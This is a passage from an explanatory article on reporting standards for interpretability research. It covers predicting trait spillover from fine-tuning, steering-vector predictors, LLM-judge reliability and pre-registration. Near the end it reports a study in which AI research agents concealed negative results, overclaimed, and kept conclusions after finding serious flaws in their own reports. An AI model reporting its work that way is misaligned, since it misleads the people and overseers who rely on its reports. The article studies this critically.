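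Changing which layers are trained had a larger effect. The researchers compared runs that updated only the last three layers with runs that updated only the first three, pairing runs with about the same rate of unsafe advice in the training subject. Where that rate was at least 50%, the runs that updated the last three layers had a lower rate in new subjects, by a median of 28 percentage points. A line fitted to ordinary fine-tuning runs would probably overestimate how far unsafe advice spreads when only the last three layers are trained.

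These tests hold out models, but not subjects or traits. A developer could use the fitted lines to predict how a sixth model would behave on the same pair of subjects, but would need new training runs to fit a line for another pair.

### Predicting spillover among 24 traits

To study spillover, Hunter and colleagues induced each of their 24 traits in up to four ways: a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. Their three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They ran each combination once and excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait barely changed. For example, half of the attempts to make the models more neurotic or more caring toward animals failed. The results therefore describe traits that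 training can change.

The table shows how well different predictors ranked the spillover from fine-tuning.

| Predictor of how training on trait A changes trait B | Rank correlation | What researchers need first |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 | Fine-tuning runs for A in those models |
| A system prompt for A in the same model | 0.58 | Answers under that prompt |
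| Drift, the average change in B from training on other traits | 0.58 | Fine-tuning runs for the other traits |
| Reinforcement learning for A in the same model | 0.42 | A training run for A |
| Forecasts from Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 | No runs |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 | Neutral training runs |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 | No runs |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 | No runs |
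| The reverse effect, of training on B on trait A | 0.18 | A training run for B |

Drift predicts that B will change by its usual amount whichever trait A the model is trained on, yet it does as well as the system prompt. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift across the 24 traits had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the differences between that model and its base model. Many kinds of fine-tuning therefore seem to undo part of what the developer's later training had added. A general pull toward the middle of the scale explains some of this, but the correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for each trait's starting level. If the three models drift in similar ways, drift also accounts for part of the 0.71.

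The 0.71 is good evidence that spillover carries over between these models under the same training. It is weaker evidence about new models and new data, because two of the three models are closely related and all three trained on the same 50 examples per trait. If the cooperation examples also sounded compliant, each model could have picked up the same side effect from them. An experiment with an earlier model supports this concern. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on neutral answers written by other models, and its traits moved toward the writer's. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and 0.71 when GPT-4.1-mini did, but only 0.38, no better than chance, when Nemotron did. A stronger test would train the same model on two independently written sets of examples for each trait.

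Each combination was run only once, so it is also unclear how much of the remaining error is predictable. The three models' spillover tables correlate at 0.69 on average. If repeating the runs with new seeds gave a table that correlated with the first at only 0.80, the tables of models with identical true spillover would also correlate at no more than 0.80.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the definitions and test questions for every trait but saw no results. The correlation between its forecasts and spillover ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, depending on which theory of generalization the researchers asked it to assume. Asking it for an intuitive guess worked about as well as asking it to assume the best theory.

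These figures are all rank correlations, so they don't measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. Where the human trait correlations implied a sizable change, the observed change was typically only 63% as large. A developer predicting whether a harmful trait will cross a limit would also need the held-out error, measured on the same scale as the limit.

### When behavior and activations did not match

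Hunter and colleagues also tested whether traits that change together in behavior have similar directions in activation space. They used 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base from an earlier version of the study. For each copy, they averaged the activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts and subtracted the average measured before fine-tuning. The resulting difference is close to what the invented team projects onto its trait directions.

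All 276 pairs of these shifts had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84. A component shared by all the trained traits made up about half the length of each shift. The researchers removed it and then compared traits that behave as opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources. The shifts for these traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Only one of the six groups of traits found in behavior, a group centered on empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

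This result is a reason not to assume that the angle between two activation shifts predicts how two behaviors will affect each other. A projection can track one trait well during training even if the geometry of many traits does not match their behavior. Activations and behavior may still be linked, since the test covers only one model and neutral prompts may not bring out the relevant differences.

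### Which behaviors can researchers steer?

Researchers have also tested whether a measurement made before steering predicts which behaviors a direction can change. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how far apart examples with and without a behavior were, for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of famous people. They expected steering to work better when the examples were further apart, but the correlation between this separation and the average trait score of the steered answers was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

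With 50 behaviors, the 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.24, so the result is evidence against a strong relationship but not a weak one. The result is also hard to interpret because the paper describes separation as a difference in activations in one place and as a difference in trait expression in another. In addition, the outcome is the level of the trait after steering, not the change that steering caused, so a behavior that the model already shows without steering can score well.

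Two other measurements did correlate with steering success in the 36 two-choice datasets of Braun and colleagues. In datasets that scored higher on either measure, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer answers the wrong way. One measure is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering direction and the activation difference for each pair of examples. The other, d′, is the distance between the average projections of the two kinds of examples, divided by their typical standard deviation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examines both in detail.

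Agreement among the individual differences could matter because the steering direction is their average, so differences that point in conflicting directions partly cancel. If all the differences have length L and their average has length S, their average cosine similarity with the steering direction is exactly S/L. In the easiest datasets to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering direction, which implies a cosine of roughly 0.5. In the hardest, it was more than four times as long, which implies less than 0.25. When the cosine is that low, adding one fixed direction will move many prompts in a direction that has little to do with the behavior.

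d′ may also have succeeded where Bas and Novak's measure failed because it divides by the scatter. A gap of 4 between the averages gives a d′ of 4 if the standard deviation is 1, but 0.5 if it is 8. Bhattarai and Alhanai's best predictor of steerability also divides the distance between two averages by the scatter, and it worked across six models. However, Braun's results come from one model and multiple-choice answers, whereas Bas and Novak had a judge score free text, so the kind of outcome measured could explain the difference instead.

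*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens to predict steering effects. Its predictor was the share of prompts for which the lens reads the correct next word from the activations at the best layer. Across 24 sets of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect in each of five models. Among sets where the share exceeded 10%, the correlation was still 0.86 in Qwen 7B and 0.84 in Llama 8B, so it doesn't just reflect a contrast between concepts that the lens can read and concepts that it can't.

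The measure also transferred between models. Values from Gemma 2B predicted steering in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, so a developer could screen concepts on a smaller model first. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* similarly found that the same datasets tend to be easy or hard to steer in different models. But Billa's predictor failed on a first group of prompt sets that differed in format and number of possible answers, with a correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.54). Billa built the matched sets to remove those differences. The high correlations therefore apply to single-word answers in a uniform format, and extending them to sycophancy in open conversation would require a new test.

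### Few traits and many

The persona study reports a median R² of up to 0.94 with two traits, while the best predictor in the 24-trait study reaches a rank correlation of 0.71. R² on left-out models and rank correlation are different scales, and the tasks differ too. The persona study tests the same trait on new subjects, while the 24-trait study predicts how training on one trait changes a different one, which is probably harder. The gap therefore does not show that prediction gets worse as researchers add traits. The steering studies show no clear pattern by size either, since predictors worked on 24 prompt sets, 36 datasets and 150 concepts but not on 50 behaviors.

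Hunter and colleagues' predictions from human psychology allow a fairer comparison, because the predictor, the models and the judge stay the same while the traits vary. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 for spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence. For self-preservation it was −0.14, and across the whole set it was 0.32. A team that studied only the first four traits would have concluded that human psychology predicts spillover well.

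## What should a study report for its correlation to be trusted?

A reader who sees only "r = 0.90, n = 240" can't tell how many datasets produced the 240 points, how many layers the team tried or how well the judge agrees with people. The invented team could supply most of this from files it already has. The table below separates what every study can report from what only stronger claims need.

| What to report | Why | Needed for |
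|---|---|---|
| What each point stands for, and the number of traits, datasets, runs, seeds, models and model families | The count at the level of the claim limits how far the result extends | Every study |
| An interval that treats whole groups as the observations, with within-group correlations beside the pooled one | Related points make the textbook interval too narrow, and group differences alone can produce a high r | Every study |
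| Every layer, direction, token position, cut-off and exclusion rule tried | The best of many results overstates the relationship | Every study |
| The judge's version, prompt and settings, and its agreement with itself and with people | Random errors usually lower r, and shared biases can create it | Every study |
| Results for shuffled scores and for the strongest simple baseline | A projection can beat chance and still add nothing | Every study |
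| Raw projections, answers and scores | Readers can then recompute everything above | Every study |
| Error on datasets, traits or models that played no part in building the predictor | A good fit to old cases may not carry over | Claims to predict |
| Several seeds and several unrelated model families | One run of one model may be unusual | Claims about models in general |
| An intervention, compared with control directions | Something else may drive both variables | Claims about causes |
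| A margin fixed in advance | A non-significant result may only mean too little data | Claims that there is no relationship or no difference |
| A dated analysis plan | Readers can see which choices came before the results | Claims to have tested a hypothesis |

### What every study can afford

Counts of questions, models and graded answers are easy to report and can change a conclusion. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether chatbots give patients less medical help than they give doctors who ask about the same case. Asking as a doctor raised the share of essential advice given by 13.1 percentage points for advice that safety training might discourage, such as a schedule for coming off a sedative, and by 1.7 points for other essential advice. The difference between these increases had p < 0.0001 in the main analysis, p = 0.0008 across 40 combinations of question pair and model, and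 p = 0.07 across the eight question pairs. All 2,484 graded pieces of advice came from those eight pairs. For a claim about new medical questions, 0.07 is the relevant value, and readers can find it because the paper reports all three.

A study that uses a language model as a judge should report both the model's name and how it was prompted, because both can affect the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had six language models choose between the same business models 20 times each. The share of choices for option A ranged from 15% to 100%, depending on the judge. In another test, GPT-4o scored a business plan on ten qualities, either in one request or in ten separate ones. The difference in format changed the scores for one quality by about 15 points out of 100. A study that scores several traits should therefore say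 whether the judge scored them in one request or separately.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend logging the judge model's provider, version, date and settings, and keeping a fixed set of texts to rescore whenever any of these changes. They also recommend at least three wordings of the prompt and five to 20 repeats of each, ideally with judges from two model families. Their minimum is 15 or 30 calls per text, depending on the kind of output, so 8,000 answers would take at least 120,000 calls. A study that averages over many answers would do better to run the full set of prompts and repeats on a random sample of 200 answers, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 calls, and use its remaining calls to judge new answers once each.

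They suggest that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, which means 400 to 800 labels for 8,000 answers. If the answers are independent, 400 labels are enough to estimate the correlation between the judge's error and the projection to within about 0.10, and 800 are enough to estimate it to within about 0.07. A team with only 200 labels can still report the wider interval.

Null models can also require little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many of them need no retraining, and that shuffling labels or randomly rotating activations takes at most one forward pass. With 20 null results, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a real result can be significant at the 0.05 level only if it beats all 20. A team that tests 32 layers separately with Bonferroni's correction would need 639 null results, but 20 are enough if it instead tests the maximum over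 all layers.

Raw outputs let readers check decisions that a summary leaves out. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting final answers raised one model's score on school mathematics from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its outputs stayed the same. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, one stored in a smaller form to save memory, performs about as well as the original. None of the claims came with the individual outputs for the tasks behind it.

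Authors need records too. Earlier versions of *IatroBench* compared two judges' scores for different responses to the same questions. Matching the scores correctly lowered Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, from 0.066 in the previous version to 0.014. For 245 responses, Gringras kept the omission scores but not the other ratings, so nobody can recompute several of the paper's secondary results. The invented team could avoid this by saving a small file with the answers, their scores and 7,680 projections (80 checkpoints × 3 traits × 32 layers).

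### What the existing proposals leave out

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which behavior they are explaining and what kinds of explanation they allow, and then to report how well the best explanation fits, how uncertain it is and which null models it beats. Of the proposals discussed here, only theirs also requires researchers to ask whether incompatible explanations fit equally well. But it has no rule for counting related models or checkpoints and does not address errors in an LLM judge. The recommended uncertainty estimate that needs the least compute, a bootstrap over saved activations, leaves out the variation between training runs. The proposal covers that variation only in a general call for sensitivity analyses over seeds and datasets.

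Camuffo and colleagues cover the judge in much more detail and recommend resampling whole groups when data are clustered. They wrote their protocol for business research, so it contains nothing about layers, directions or randomized networks. They also treat each model family as an independent coder, although different companies' judges often make the same mistakes.

Singh's standard requires a study to declare a margin, run a paired test at that margin, report how many individual answers changed, compare its sample size with the size needed, and release the answers. The number of changed answers matters because gains and losses can cancel out in overall accuracy. Of 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy, yet in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Singh designed the standard for comparing two similar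 models on questions with right and wrong answers, so it does not cover a search over layers or scores from an LLM judge.

Informal advice to interpretability researchers is to worry about independence more than other statistical assumptions, and to collect more data when p is only about 0.02. Real effects usually produce smaller p-values than that in a study with enough power. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at p < 0.05, about 74% of its significant results will have p < 0.01 and 39% will have p < 0.001. A paper full of p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore suspicious. To support a claim about new datasets, though, a study needs more datasets, not just more data from the same ones.

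### Pre-registration in practice

To pre-register a study, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses, measures and tests before they collect or analyze the data. Readers can then distinguish confirmatory tests, chosen in advance, from exploratory ones, chosen after seeing results. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) add that writing a plan makes researchers decide early what will count as success.

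Gringras registered eight hypotheses for *IatroBench*, and an appendix lists each registered test beside the one run. Gringras planned to score every response from the main experiment with a detailed protocol and to exclude pilot data. But 540 of the 785 protocol scores came from a pilot, and only 245 of the 3,600 main responses were scored this way.

One hypothesis was that each of six models would typically score above 0.5 on a scale of harmful omissions from 0 to 4. The analysis as run supported this for all six, with the weakest result, for GPT-5.2, at p ≈ 0.00003. This analysis treated each response as a separate observation and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers the worst possible score. The registered analysis, which averaged the responses to each scenario and excluded empty answers, supported the hypothesis for five models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). The general finding holds under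 both analyses, and the table shows readers that the GPT-5.2 result depends on the departure from the registered one.

Another departure is harder to dismiss because it concerns the scoring protocol, on which the paper's main results rest. Gringras had planned to check how well the protocol agreed with physicians and revise it if agreement was too low, but did not run this check. Physicians scored 100 responses, but only seven of these also had scores from the protocol. On those seven, the protocol's average score was 1.43, while the two physicians averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The physicians used a more lenient rubric, which probably explains part of the gap.

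A preregistered test can still be too small to be informative. Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between the help they give doctors and patients, and tested this as registered on five models. The rank correlation was 0.10. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, only five give a correlation of at least 0.90, the lowest value with p < 0.05. The prediction could therefore pass only if the models fell in exactly the predicted order or with one neighboring pair swapped. Gringras acknowledges the low power and also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to ignore, with a margin of ±0.30. The 90% interval ran from −0.79 to 0.85, so that test was also inconclusive. Fitting the interval inside the margin would take at least 32 independent models, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

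Singh's audit shows how a registered plan can help reveal a mistake in how it was interpreted. Singh planned to judge whether each claim's evaluation was large enough using a margin of two percentage points, and also using the claim's own margin "when it states one". At first, one of 12 claims fell short. Singh then treated the largest difference that each source reported as that source's margin, which raised the count to five, and a further decision made it four. That count was public for ten days. But none of the sources had stated a margin, so Singh withdrew the interpretation in a dated amendment, and the count returned to one, out of 11 claims. Without the original wording and the dated changes, readers could not have seen that the higher count came from a choice made after the first result.

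The invented team could write its plan on one page. The team would name the dataset as the unit of analysis, choose one main correlation and fix the cut-off for harmful answers. It would also state how it will choose a layer, handle incoherent answers and deal with a failed training run.

### Matching words to evidence

Joshi and colleagues checked how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods allow. For 186 claims from 50 papers, they rated both the method and the wording on a three-level scale: association, the effect of an intervention, and a counterfactual. A counterfactual is a claim about what the model would have done on one particular input if something inside it had been different. In roughly half of the claims, readers could take the wording as at least one level stronger than the method. For example, some authors had shown that replacing activations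 changes a model's behavior on average, but used words such as "encodes", which can be read as a counterfactual claim.

This result is best read as the share of claims that are open to misunderstanding, not as evidence that half of the findings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues call their audit a pilot study and attribute the mismatches to the field's unsettled vocabulary. They assigned common verbs to levels by a rule, but researchers may use "encodes" out of habit without meaning anything causal. The annotators' ratings of their own confidence agreed little better than chance (α = 0.11), so those ratings can't show which mismatches are clear-cut.

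Their scale places correlations and successful predictions at the same level because both are associations. The table below separates them because developers need to know which one they have.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A high r on the datasets used to choose the layer | "correlates with sycophancy scores across eight datasets" | "predicts sycophancy" |
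| Small errors on new datasets, with the layer and line fixed beforehand | "predicts sycophancy scores on new datasets for these two models" | "predicts sycophancy in language models" |
| Small errors from measurements taken before the behavior appears | "forecasts sycophancy in these training runs" | "explains why sycophancy appears" |
| Steering that changes behavior more than control directions do | "adding this direction increases sycophancy on the tested prompts" | "is the sycophancy mechanism" |

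The last row concerns sufficient and necessary causes. If adding a direction makes a model more sycophantic, the direction is sufficient to shift the behavior on average. It may not be necessary, because the model may produce sycophancy in other ways, so removing the direction might change little. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing for both sufficiency and necessity. They also warn that a successful intervention shows that researchers have found *a* circuit for a behavior, but calling it "the circuit" implies that they have ruled out others.

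### Objections to stricter standards

A p-value adds nothing when an effect is large and stable enough. In *IatroBench*, for example, the detailed protocol scored omissions an average of 0.91 points higher than the main LLM judge on a scale from 0 to 4. The 95% interval is 0.83 to 1.00 when Gringras resamples combinations of scenario and model, and 0.80 to 1.03 when resampling whole scenarios. A large correlation deserves less trust, because differences between three model families can produce an r above 0.9 even with no relationship within any family. A study with a large effect can leave out the p-value, but it still needs to report counts, baselines and within-group results.

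Strict rules need not discourage exploration. Méloux and colleagues exempt work meant to generate hypotheses from their framework, and Olteanu and colleagues say that exploratory research does not require pre-registration. A team can plot whatever it likes, as long as it calls the result exploratory and does not present the best r as the accuracy to expect on new data.

A more serious objection is the amount of compute these standards require. Null models and bootstraps take little compute once activations are cached, but a claim about new datasets can only be tested with new training runs. A team can still learn more from the same number of runs by spreading them over more datasets. If the invented team had trained its two models on different sets of eight datasets, its 16 runs would have covered 16 datasets, and the interval for r = 0.90 would run from 0.73 to 0.97 instead of from 0.53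 to 0.98. But it could no longer compare the two models on the same data. A team that can't train on more datasets can make a narrower claim, which requires no new runs.

Finally, researchers can follow a checklist without considering why each item matters. Olteanu and colleagues cite a hypothesis that researchers in fields with established standards follow good practice more often but report doing so less often. They also criticize papers that present every available metric without explaining why any is appropriate.

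AI agents' reviews of their own research are a clear example of a ritual check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of language model and agent software on 100 research tasks, and each of the 800 runs ended with the agent reviewing its own report. In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw and left its conclusion unchanged. In 78.1% it overclaimed and concealed negative results, and in 77.5% it drew a conclusion that its method did not support. Another AI agent assigned these labels. The exact rates are uncertain, because in 50 runs that experts also labeled, about 15% of the failures the labeling agent reported were ones the experts had not found. The pattern still appeared in all eight combinations.

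Fei and colleagues found that the evidence against a false claim was usually in the agent's own files. This suggests that someone other than the author or agent that did the analysis should recompute the main numbers from the released files, which would help keep reporting standards from becoming a ritual. A reader with the raw scores can check whether the interval treats eight datasets as eight observations, which a ticked box saying "we considered clustering" does not show. The proposals compared here still rest more on argument and examples than on evidence that papers following them hold up better.

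### Rewriting the invented claim

The invented team's first abstract might have said that trait projections "predict misaligned behavior in language models (r = 0.90, n = 240, p < 10⁻⁸⁰)". Assuming that r is still 0.90 when each dataset is one point, an honest version would be:

> In an exploratory study of two fine-tuned models, trait projections at the best of 32 layers correlated with one LLM judge's scores across eight datasets (r = 0.90). The 95% interval, 0.53 to 0.98, is not adjusted for the choice of layer. With that adjustment, p is at most 0.07. Accuracy on new datasets, traits and models has not been tested.

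The table would go with it.

| Level | Count | What the count limits |
|---|---|---|
| Plotted points | 240 | Nothing by itself, because the points are related |
| Checkpoints | 80, worth about 21 independent ones in the earlier example | Claims about new runs on the same datasets |
| Training runs | 16 | Claims about new runs on the same datasets |
| Datasets | 8 | Claims about new fine-tuning data |
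| Traits | 3 | Claims about other behaviors |
| Base models | 2, or about 1.2 if they are closely related | Claims about other models |
| Seeds for each model and dataset | 1 | Any estimate of variation between repeated runs |
| Judges | 1, with no human check | Claims about behavior, as opposed to one judge's scores |
| Layers searched | 32 | How far to trust the size of r |
| Held-out datasets, traits or models | 0 | Any claim to predict |

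The most useful next step would be to keep the layer and the fitted line unchanged, fine-tune both models on eight new datasets, and compare the predicted scores with the real ones. If r were 0.90 again, its p-value of 0.002 would need no correction for the search. If the errors were also small enough for the decision at hand, the team could use the word "predicts" for new datasets on these two models.
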